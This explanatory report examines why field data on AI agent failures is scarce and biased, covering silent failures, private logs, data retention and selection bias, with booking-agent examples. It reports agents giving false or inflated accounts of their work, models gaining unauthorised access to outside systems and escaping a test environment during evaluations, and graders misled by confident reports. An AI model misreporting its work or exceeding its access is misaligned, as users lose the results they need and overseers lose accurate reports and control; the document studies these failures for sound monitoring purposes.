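# Scarcity, privacy limits and selection bias in field data on AI agent failures

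## What field data must show to check a laboratory test

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. It can run code, send messages, search a database or book a flight, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last. Developers test agents before release to learn how they will fail, but only field data, meaning records of how agents behave when people use them outside a test, can show whether those tests predict failures in real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) do not by themselves reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world, and understanding a system's risk requires examining real deployments. Field data on agents is scarce and skewed because many failures go unnoticed, companies keep most logs private, privacy protection removes detail, and public databases of AI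 incidents over-represent dramatic events.

### A booking agent and a timeout

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given day. The agent searches, picks a fare, holds the seat, confirms the booking and reports back. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) set agents tasks like this in a simulated travel system with four tools: flight search, seat hold, booking confirmation and itinerary display. Engineers call the stored record of such a run a trace. It contains the instructions, everything the model wrote, each tool call and each result.

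If the confirmation tool times out, the agent receives an error message instead of a booking reference. It may retry and succeed, or give up. It may also wrongly tell the traveller that the seat is booked. If the first request went through and only the reply was lost, a retry may book the seat twice.

A perturbation test creates this situation on purpose by changing the agent's inputs, tools or environment and checking whether the agent still succeeds. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. The agent first runs with working tools while the software records every tool response. The agent then repeats the task, and the software replays the recorded responses except for one, which it replaces with a fault such as a timeout. Everything else stays the same, so if the two traces diverge after the altered response, the fault is the likely cause. Mazumder and Lia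 tested five agent configurations on ten timeout scenarios, and each configuration passed between three and all ten.

Such a test measures a conditional failure rate, which is how often the agent fails given that a timeout has occurred. Learning this from ordinary use would take a long time, because timeouts may be rare. But the test can't measure how rare they are, because the tester decides when they happen. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) made the first tool call fail in every sample of its timeout test, so that all models would face the error at the same step. It also tied each of its 22 kinds of perturbation to a published study or a bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub. That is good evidence that the fault happens somewhere, but it doesn't show whether the fault affects one booking in ten or one in ten thousand.

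Gupta injected faults at several hand-picked rates. At the medium setting, 17.5% of tool calls had a fault. Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. All the tasks were synthetic and the estimate used no field data, so the advice extrapolates from fault rates that nobody had observed. In the same experiments, agents facing only timeouts still completed 98.75% of their tasks.

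### From a test result to a field rate

Let c stand for a condition that a task can meet, such as "a tool timed out" or "no tool timed out", and define the conditions so that every task falls under exactly one of them. Then:

field failure rate = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c), summed over all conditions c

P(c) is the share of field tasks that meet condition c, and P(failure | c) is the share of those tasks that the agent fails. A laboratory test estimates P(failure | c). Field data must supply P(c) and then confirm that the product of the two matches the share of all field tasks that meet c and that the agent fails.

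Suppose, for illustration, that the booking agent fails 30% of tasks with a timeout and 5% of tasks without one, and that 2% of field tasks have a timeout. The predicted field failure rate is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bookings, 20 have a timeout and 6 of those fail, while 49 of the other 980 fail. So 49 of the 55 failures occur without the fault that the test targeted, and a small error in the 5% would change the prediction more than a large error in the 30%.

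This is why a tester must measure the undisturbed failure rate with the same care. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and compared the final state of each run with that of a separate fault-free run. The two matched in 59.6% of trials after a timeout, but two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. That difference is within ordinary variation between runs. Without the fault-free comparison, a tester might blame timeouts for all of the roughly 40% of trials that didn't match.

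Software engineers have long used the same sum for conventional programs. They call the P(c) values an operational profile, which is the probability distribution over the kinds of demand users place on a system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as its probability of running without failure over a specified number of future tasks, under a given operational profile. By this definition, a benchmark score does not measure field reliability when the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from that of users.

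*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the sum to systems of several cooperating agents and adds a way to express uncertainty about the profile. If a log of M tasks contains m tasks of some kind, the expected share of that kind lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the analyst gives to prior assumptions. With s = 2, a log of 50 bookings containing one timeout gives a range of 1.9% to 5.8%, and the predicted failure rate for the booking agent runs from 5.5% to 6.4%. A log of 1,000 bookings with 20 timeouts narrows the share to between 2.0% and 2.2%. The range reflects only the choice of prior assumptions, and chance variation in the log adds further uncertainty. The paper's case study, on extracting chemical hazard statements from web pages, had no usage log, so it declares a profile of 20% easy and 80% hard cases.

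The choice of profile can double the predicted failure rate. Field measurements of timeouts are rare, but *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one. In three months of logs from six software developers who worked with coding agents, 81 of 52,953 shell commands hit a time limit, or about 0.15%. In Gupta's medium setting, timeouts make up a quarter of the injected faults and affect about 4.4% of tool calls. The formula uses rates per task, so these rates per call have to be converted. Gupta's travel tasks took 5.4 calls on average. If timeouts struck each call independently, about 0.8% of bookings would meet one at the developers' rate and about 21% at the benchmark's. The same booking agent, with the same 30% and 5% failure rates, would then have a predicted failure rate of 5.2% or 10.4%. Neither prediction is safe to apply to a real airline, because the developers' timeouts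 came from command lines rather than a booking system, and the benchmark's were injected.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats tasks as independent. Memory and tool use can link the outcome of one agent task to the next, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their model to tasks that each start in a fresh session. Timeouts, for example, are not independent, because they cluster during an outage and retries fail as well. Zhou and colleagues and Kraishan all injected a fault that occurs once and then goes away, so the failure rate from such a test probably understates the rate during an outage.

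### What a check needs

To test the 5.5% prediction, a field dataset has to use the laboratory's definition of failure, show how often each condition occurs, count the tasks agents attempted, and include tasks regardless of how they turned out.

Tests define failure differently. In Mazumder and Lia's timeout test, an agent passes if it acknowledges the problem and does not invent a result, so an agent that books nothing and admits it passes. The same agent fails Gupta's test, which requires a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. A laboratory rate under one rule and a field rate under the other could therefore differ widely even if the agent behaved the same way in both settings. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, by fixing their graders in advance. These graders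 are language models that label conversations, for example as failed or not failed, and they are given the same instructions before and after a model's release. The graders may still make mistakes, but the definition of failure stays the same.

The field data and the test must also define conditions in the same way. Of the 81 timeouts in the developers' logs, 27 came from loops that the agent had written to wait for a build or some other unfinished job. A tester who injects a timeout means to simulate a broken or slow service, so a field count that includes these loops overstates how often that happens. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) altered an airline booking tool so that it reported a successful change to a reservation while the stored reservation stayed the same. An agent can reread the reservation before it tells the traveller that the change succeeded, or only afterwards.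 Across four kinds of fault, they found 44 runs in which the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in 17 runs, and afterwards in 27. Ignoring available evidence is a different failure from acting before any exists, even though the injected fault and the outcome look identical in a summary table.

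A single measurement of how often each condition occurs will not stay valid for long. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* covers calls to language models by more than a thousand customers of the company, which sells monitoring software. It reports that 5% of these calls returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March. These figures count model calls, not tool calls or tasks, and Datadog acknowledges that its customers are an imperfect sample of the market. Even so, a profile from one month could be badly off in the next. The software around the model also affects how often a condition occurs. In public runs of a command-line benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that between 0.7% and 6.6% of calls had not returned when the software checked on them, depending on how it connected the agent to the command line.

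Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure, here the number of bookings attempted, and is the denominator of the failure rate. Fifty-five failed bookings are a failure rate of 5.5% if the agent attempted 1,000 and 0.55% if it attempted 10,000. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely people use the system and how often each use does harm. They suggest writing every monitoring question in a fixed form that names the subject, the opportunity, the event and the period. For the booking agent, the question might be "Among bookings in which a tool timed out, how many per month ended without the reservation the traveller wanted?"

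Answering that question requires knowing how many tasks met the condition, not only the overall failure rate. If the field rate is exactly 5.5%, the laboratory may have been right. But the rate would also be 5.5% if timeouts affected 10% of bookings and caused failure in only 10% of those (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.055), because two errors would cancel. Williams and colleagues found that errors in their forecasts could partly cancel in a similar way, one from a change in what users asked and the other from differences between the simulated and real environments. Telling such errors apart requires a record of which tasks met a timeout, including those that succeeded, and a lot of tasks. A complete record of 1,000 bookings would contain about 20 timeouts, and if 6 of those bookings failed, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 15% to 52%.

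The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Selection bias arises when the chance of being recorded depends on what is being measured. A file of customer complaints has this bias because travellers who reach the airport without a seat write in, and those whose bookings worked do not. The file also leaves out some failures. The chance that a given kind of failure enters a dataset is its inclusion probability, which is presumably higher for a missing seat than for a slightly overpriced fare. When this probability varies between kinds of failure, their proportions in the dataset differ from those in the field.

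*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The papers focused on planning and reasoning, while the GitHub records were mostly about tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect what people report and can observe rather than how common each kind of failure is. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem within the conversations they could access by drawing user messages uniformly at random before anyone knew how the new model would respond. Using real messages also makes the model less likely to recognise a test and behave differently, but most outside researchers don't have access to such a pool of messages.

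### Where a failure can be lost

A failed booking can drop out of the record at several points. The traveller or the operator has to notice it. The system has to have logged the run, and someone who wants to study it needs access to the log. Privacy processing has to leave enough detail to tell what went wrong. For the failure to become public, somebody must report it, and the editors of an incident database must find the report and judge that it belongs there. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into public databases as a funnel of successive filters whose biases multiply. If failures had to pass all six points and half got through each one, one in 64 would remain.

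## Failures that nobody notices or reports

A failed booking can be counted only if something signals the failure, the signal reaches a person, and that person understands it and tells someone else. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies silent failures, in which the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Sometimes there is no signal. In other cases, software discards the signal or a language model turns it into a plausible account of something else. A person who sees the problem may still not recognise it as a failure or bother to report it.

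### Failures that produce no error

In many agent failures, every command succeeds but the result is wrong, so there is no error message like the one a timeout produces. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the codebase and reported "Done". The pull request never received the changes. The user found out because the pull request page still showed conflicts.

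A false success message, like the one from the altered airline tool in *SSCBench*, hides a failure in the same way. In an experiment from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received such a message and declared the task finished without checking the order. The trace contains a success code and a task marked complete, so an analyst would have to look up the order to find the failure.

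An action that never happens can leave even less evidence. Wu describes a daily analysis job that passed its tests and went live but never ran, because nobody had added it to the system's schedule. Since the job never started, it wrote no log. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory stayed empty because one path through the software never called the function that saves to it. The paper proposes checking that the number of stored memories grows. Such a check works only if somebody has thought in advance about what should happen.

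### Errors that software discards

Programmers often write code that catches an error and carries on, so that one bad request doesn't stop a long job, but the same code can hide a total failure. In another case from *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, a model rejected every request because of an unsupported setting, and the surrounding software caught the error each time. Every task ended after one model call, and the run finished with a plausible-looking log.

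An error message can also lose information before it reaches a person. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota. The provider's response explained this, but three layers of software each passed on less of the explanation, and the alert that reached the owner did not indicate what to fix. Wu counts this as a silent failure even though an alert arrived, and concedes that reasonable observers might classify two or three of the study's incidents differently.

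Monitoring software has the same weakness. One of Wu's audit programs counted the checks that failed but not those that crashed, so it printed "all invariants hold" while many checks weren't working. In another case, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. The fault became apparent only when a new check failed to flag a planted violation.

### Errors that a model turns into a plausible account

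A conventional program that receives an error message instead of data will usually crash or print nonsense, but a language model may write a fluent paragraph about the message. In one case Wu traces, a malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the model service returned an error. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel from which the next step read its data. The next model, whose job was to find common themes in the owner's notes, received a list of error messages and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest without triggering an alarm. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible". The most important repair was a single operator that sent the log messages to a separate channel.

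More often, the false account is the agent's own report on its work. Yang, He and colleagues compared a random sample of reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, with the session traces. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, including minor errors such as a wrong count of to-do items. In a separate set of 339 claims, where users had challenged the agent and it had then admitted or corrected the error, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

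Agents also often fail to report their failures in laboratory tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested agents on long programming projects. The agent reported completion and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of the steps that failed and 73% of the steps that passed, so such a report was only 1.4 times as likely after success as after failure. Two Claude models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review and found that they left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

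A company looking for these failures in its logs will probably use a grader, and the same reports can mislead graders. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), language models acting as judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. The remedy is to give the grader the trace and tell it what to check. Yang, He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and traces. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given instructions based on the kinds of false claim the team had catalogued.

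### Twenty-two silent failures in one personal assistant

Wu's study is a rare record of how long such failures last and who finds them. The system is a personal assistant that connects several language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. Wu built it, owns it and is its main user. It had 4,286 unit tests, which are automatic tests of individual pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. To be included, a failure had to have reached the live system and continued for some time while every automatic indicator looked healthy, and Wu had to have completed a full analysis of its cause. Wu sorted the incidents by the mechanism that hid the error.

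| Class of cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events within other incidents | A standard tool on the Mac crashed on an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A component searched three places for a file that was in a fourth, and ran without its filter for five days |
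| Error discarded or stripped of its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the owner as "Bad Gateway" |
| Model turns bad input into false content | 4 | The invented Hugging Face crisis |
| Skipped operational step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a note under a file name that the system reserved for a control function. From then on, the model answered every message with a fixed code, the messaging software removed the code before delivery, and the user received nothing. The 60-day failure took so long to explain because macOS denied both the scheduled programs and the diagnostic tools access to the backup disk. The diagnostic tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

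People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at what the assistant had sent, as a user would. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week for reading the output, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the configuration checks in place at the time could have prevented them. The checks would have fully caught none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

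An incident entered the study only if the automatic indicators had missed it, so the 15 incidents could not include a failure that the checks stopped in advance. The 0% therefore doesn't show what share of all failures the checks prevent. Wu makes a similar point about the unit tests, which found almost none of the incidents partly because any problem they caught never became an incident.

The study has other limits because it covers one system and was done by that system's owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had also helped to build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The 70% is a rough share from a one-person household, where the owner reads the output closely and knows what it should look like. A customer of an airline's booking agent has neither advantage, so people might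 catch a smaller share there. The study also omits every failure that was still silent when it ended. The assistant had been running only since early March, so the study couldn't have recorded a failure that stayed silent for much more than three months. The list of incidents excludes job runs that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Wu expects the mechanisms to appear in similar systems but doesn't claim that their frequencies will carry over. The study does show that failures can last for weeks in a heavily tested system whose owner is looking for them.

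### Complaints about Claude Code

In Wu's system, the person who noticed a problem could also investigate it, but in a commercial product users notice problems and the company investigates them, so information can get lost between the two. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a case of this in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which three separate changes made worse over about seven weeks.

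On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the new setting, which the company considered an acceptable tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

A change on 26 March was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it made its earlier choices, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder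 to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

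Users had been complaining since early March. Anthropic began investigating then, but at first found the complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Some users may not have complained. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), a trade press article, reported that users assumed the problem was their own.

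Anthropic says it was eventually able to make the fixes because people used the program's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Relying on such reports favours failures that users can reproduce, and a fault that appears only after an idle hour is hard to demonstrate to anyone else. The postmortem doesn't give the number of complaints or affected sessions, so readers can't work out what fraction of bad sessions led to a report.

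### Intrusions found months later

People can't report a failure they haven't noticed. During security tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of three such incidents to April. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

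That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

These incidents happened in tests, not ordinary use, but the delays in discovering them are informative because the traces existed all along. The April incident went undiscovered for about three months and the January one for about seven. Anthropic found the first three in a day once another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look. An incident's discovery date may therefore depend more on when someone searched than on when agents began to fail in that way.

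### What users rate and what they correct

Many products ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but very few users do. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured this for a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%). If travellers rated failed bookings at the 2% rate, 55 failures in 1,000 bookings would produce about one rating. The sample included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so it left out people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

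Users correct agents far more often than they rate them. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yang, He and colleagues drew their sample from the same collection. Correcting an agent helps users finish the job, while rating it mostly helps the company. Ordinary users may be less persistent than the developers in SWE-chat, who had agreed to publish their sessions and whom Baumann and colleagues describe as early adopters.

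Even corrections reveal only some failures. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer and an agent were at odds. They counted an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so they missed cases where the developer silently threw the code away or repaired it by hand. Inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work made up 22.6% of the episodes. This is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared directly with the 37% of randomly drawn reports in which Yang, He and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim. The random sample is the better guide to how common such claims are because it includes reports that no user questioned.

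Objecting also takes effort. Yang, He and colleagues found that dealing with a false claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time after the user challenged it. Some users give up, and their sessions may never reach a dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much such missing sessions could inflate measured success. A language model rated the success of their recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30% it would be 51.2.

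*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest attempt to count failures that draw no reaction. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

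The 79% surely includes some errors that users noticed before leaving without comment. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof restricted the count to longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again labelled invisible. Those labels are weak evidence, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. The conversations were chats, not agent tasks. An agent's user may have more to check, such as a file or a booking, but may also be watching less closely.

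Some harmful conversations receive better ratings than ordinary ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than the average for all rated conversations when a conversation might lead a person to false beliefs, or when the person handed a moral judgement or personal decision over to the AI. It was also higher when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that clashed with their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and many of these users expressed regret. This suggests that ratings reflect the harm users recognise at the time. But users choose whether to rate, a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody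 knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Feedback therefore over-represents failures that users notice quickly, can check for themselves and blame on the agent. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can see whether the code runs. Feedback also over-represents dissatisfaction, since satisfied users often just leave. In Nam and colleagues' data, about 7% of turns expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages. Dividing complaints by all feedback would overestimate an agent's failure rate, while dividing them by all conversations would miss every failure that drew no complaint.

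Users who do complain may not identify the fault. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said they knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. Other users learn of the failure too late to object in the conversation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who later discovered that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. The user complained on a public forum, so the provider may never connect the complaint with the session trace.

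## Private logs and the public records used in their place

A user who reports a failure rarely has the full trace, and the company that receives the report may not have it either. Companies often build agents on another firm's model, so several organisations each hold part of the record of a single task. Most don't publish their part, and some delete it within weeks or never store it. Outside researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as donated chats, coding sessions on public websites and surveys of the teams that run agents.

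### Who holds which part of a trace

Suppose a travel company builds the booking agent on a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The travel company's software sends the provider a request containing the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns a message or a tool call request. The software makes the call to the airline's booking system and includes the result in its next request. A single booking takes several such rounds.

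Suppose the confirmation tool times out, the agent tries again and the traveller ends up with two seats. The model provider receives an error message and then a booking confirmation, with no sign that the first attempt also went through. The airline's system shows two valid bookings, but not why the agent made the second. The travel company has both calls in its logs, though the provider may withhold the model's full reasoning. The traveller sees two charges on a card statement. Explaining the failure requires combining several of these records.

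A cloud company may also hold part of the trace. Anthropic's documentation page *API and data retention*, as of December 2026, says that Amazon or Google processes the data when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages. If the agent operates a computer, the customer's systems store the screenshots and files. Websites the agent visits may keep records of its requests under their own policies.

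*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, collects practitioners' accounts of such problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. According to one of the papers, developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Workshop participants said they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, and that employers often don't know which AI tools their staff use through personal accounts. Logging is also difficult when a system's components run in many places. The report records which obstacles experts mention, so it can't show how often each one prevents an investigation.

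Even a provider that stores every request may be unable to tell which ones belong to the same booking. The travel company's account may send thousands of requests an hour, and Rao and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are not yet standardised. The provider could match requests by their overlapping text if each one repeats the whole conversation, but this is harder when agents shorten long conversations or hand parts of a task to subagents, which work in separate conversations. In the SWE-chat collection, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of its sessions. An agent may also use models from several providers, so that none of them receives the whole task. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 59% of the deployed agents they surveyed used more than one model, though these may come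 from the same provider.

Losing the earlier part of a conversation can make a failure impossible to recognise. A grader that sees only "book the second one" cannot tell that the traveller had earlier asked for the cheapest fare. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared users' last messages with everything they had typed before, in 670 commercial and 7,463 public conversations. The last message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had typed, and about 18% in conversations with five or more user messages. Tannenbaum attributes this mostly to last messages being short. But in 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the public ones, the last message left out a detail the user had mentioned earlier, such as a budget or a time.

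Safety monitoring has the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually for customers whose data it doesn't store. Some risks are visible only across several interactions, and OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after being told to stop.

### Why companies keep logs private

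Sheahan and Carroll (2026), researchers at OpenAI, write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that AI companies usually can't share real conversations with academics or safety organisations because the conversations are private. As a result, often only the company that built a model can see the most informative evidence about its behaviour.

Companies keep logs private partly because the logs may contain personal data that data-protection law bars them from sharing without consent. Many providers have also promised confidentiality to business customers. Rao and colleagues report both obstacles, along with fears of exposing trade secrets or creating legal liability. Some workshop participants also described a conflict of interest, in which an organisation withholds information that would be useful to society but embarrassing to itself. Consent and redaction could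 overcome some of the privacy objections, but they wouldn't give a company a reason to publish its failures.

Logs are a security risk too, because agents handle passwords and access keys. Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove credentials such as the keys to online services and databases. The developers had already posted these sessions on public websites. A company's internal logs probably contain more secrets, and missing even one could give an outsider access to the company's systems.

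Researchers who study private traces usually don't release them. *TraceDance* (2026) built tests of agent behaviour from production sessions, but its creators can't release the sessions, so nobody else can rebuild the exact tests from public data. *Trace2Eval* (2026) used coding histories from users who had signed consent agreements, and published only selected prompts and summaries. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), volunteers donated their chat histories under European data-protection rules, and the researchers promised never to release the data and to delete it within three years of completing the study. Other researchers therefore can't check how the sessions in such studies were chosen or reclassify the failures.

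### How long providers keep logs

The two largest American model developers both normally limit data storage to 30 days for business customers who connect their own software to a model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard rule of deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions that include legal requirements, enforcement of the company's usage policy and services whose storage the customer controls. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may include prompts, responses and labels from automatic classifiers.

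Some customers can arrange for the provider not to keep their prompts or responses. Under Anthropic's older form of zero data retention, the company keeps neither once it has returned an answer, but it still retains the results of its safety classifiers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its newest and most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their updates up to version 5.2, and doesn't offer the older arrangement for them without express authorisation. Eligible organisations can instead use a newer arrangement that keeps the safety data in their own storage.

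OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would continue to offer zero retention for its frontier models. To detect misuse that spans several interactions, it was testing a system in which software examines content that the customer either stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI receives only a limited signal, such as the type and severity of the suspected activity, and its staff can't read even flagged content unless the customer chooses to share it. The signal could help OpenAI stop an attacker, but an analyst studying ordinary failures would learn little from it.

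Retention also depends on the product. Claude Code transcripts that an organisation can retrieve through Anthropic's compliance interface last six years by default, while those from its hosted agent service remain until the customer deletes them. Two runs of the same model could therefore leave a complete transcript in one case and almost nothing in the other.

Some failures take much longer than 30 days to surface. The backups in Wu's personal assistant failed for 60 days before anyone explained why, and Anthropic found one intrusion by its models about seven months after it happened. Anthropic still had the traces because they came from its own tests. If a customer's agent had caused a similar incident under a 30-day rule, the provider would probably have deleted the requests long before anyone looked for them.

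Zero retention may also remove the most consequential business uses from a provider's data. OpenAI explains its policy by citing customers that handle financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. Such organisations have the strongest reasons to ask for zero retention, and their agents' mistakes may do more harm than a bug in a hobby project. Some sensitive work never reaches an outside provider. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, which a company can run on its own computers. Their reasons included high costs and rules against sharing sensitive data.

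Suppose that 30% of tasks come from customers with zero retention and fail 10% of the time, while the other 70% fail 5% of the time. The true failure rate is 6.5%, but the rate in the provider's stored logs is 5%. The logged rate could also be too high, because a bank or hospital with zero retention may supervise its agents more closely than other customers do. Without some data from the missing customers, the provider can't tell whether its logged rate is too high or too low. These customers may have kept complete logs themselves, but an analyst would need each one's permission to use them.

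### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) sets out which records would help explain a failure. It adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. The framework distinguishes system factors, which come from how developers trained and built the agent; contextual factors, which come from the task, the tools and the available information; and cognitive errors, which are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term "cognitive error" doesn't imply a human-like mind. The table applies the framework to the double booking.

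| Kind of cause | Possible cause of the double booking | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The travel company's software repeats every call that times out | Logs from that software, system documentation and a history of changes |
| Contextual | The airline's tool made the booking but its reply never arrived | Tool errors, and the state of the booking before and after each call |
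| Cognitive | The agent had instructions to check for an existing booking and overlooked them | The model's inputs, reasoning, responses and actions |

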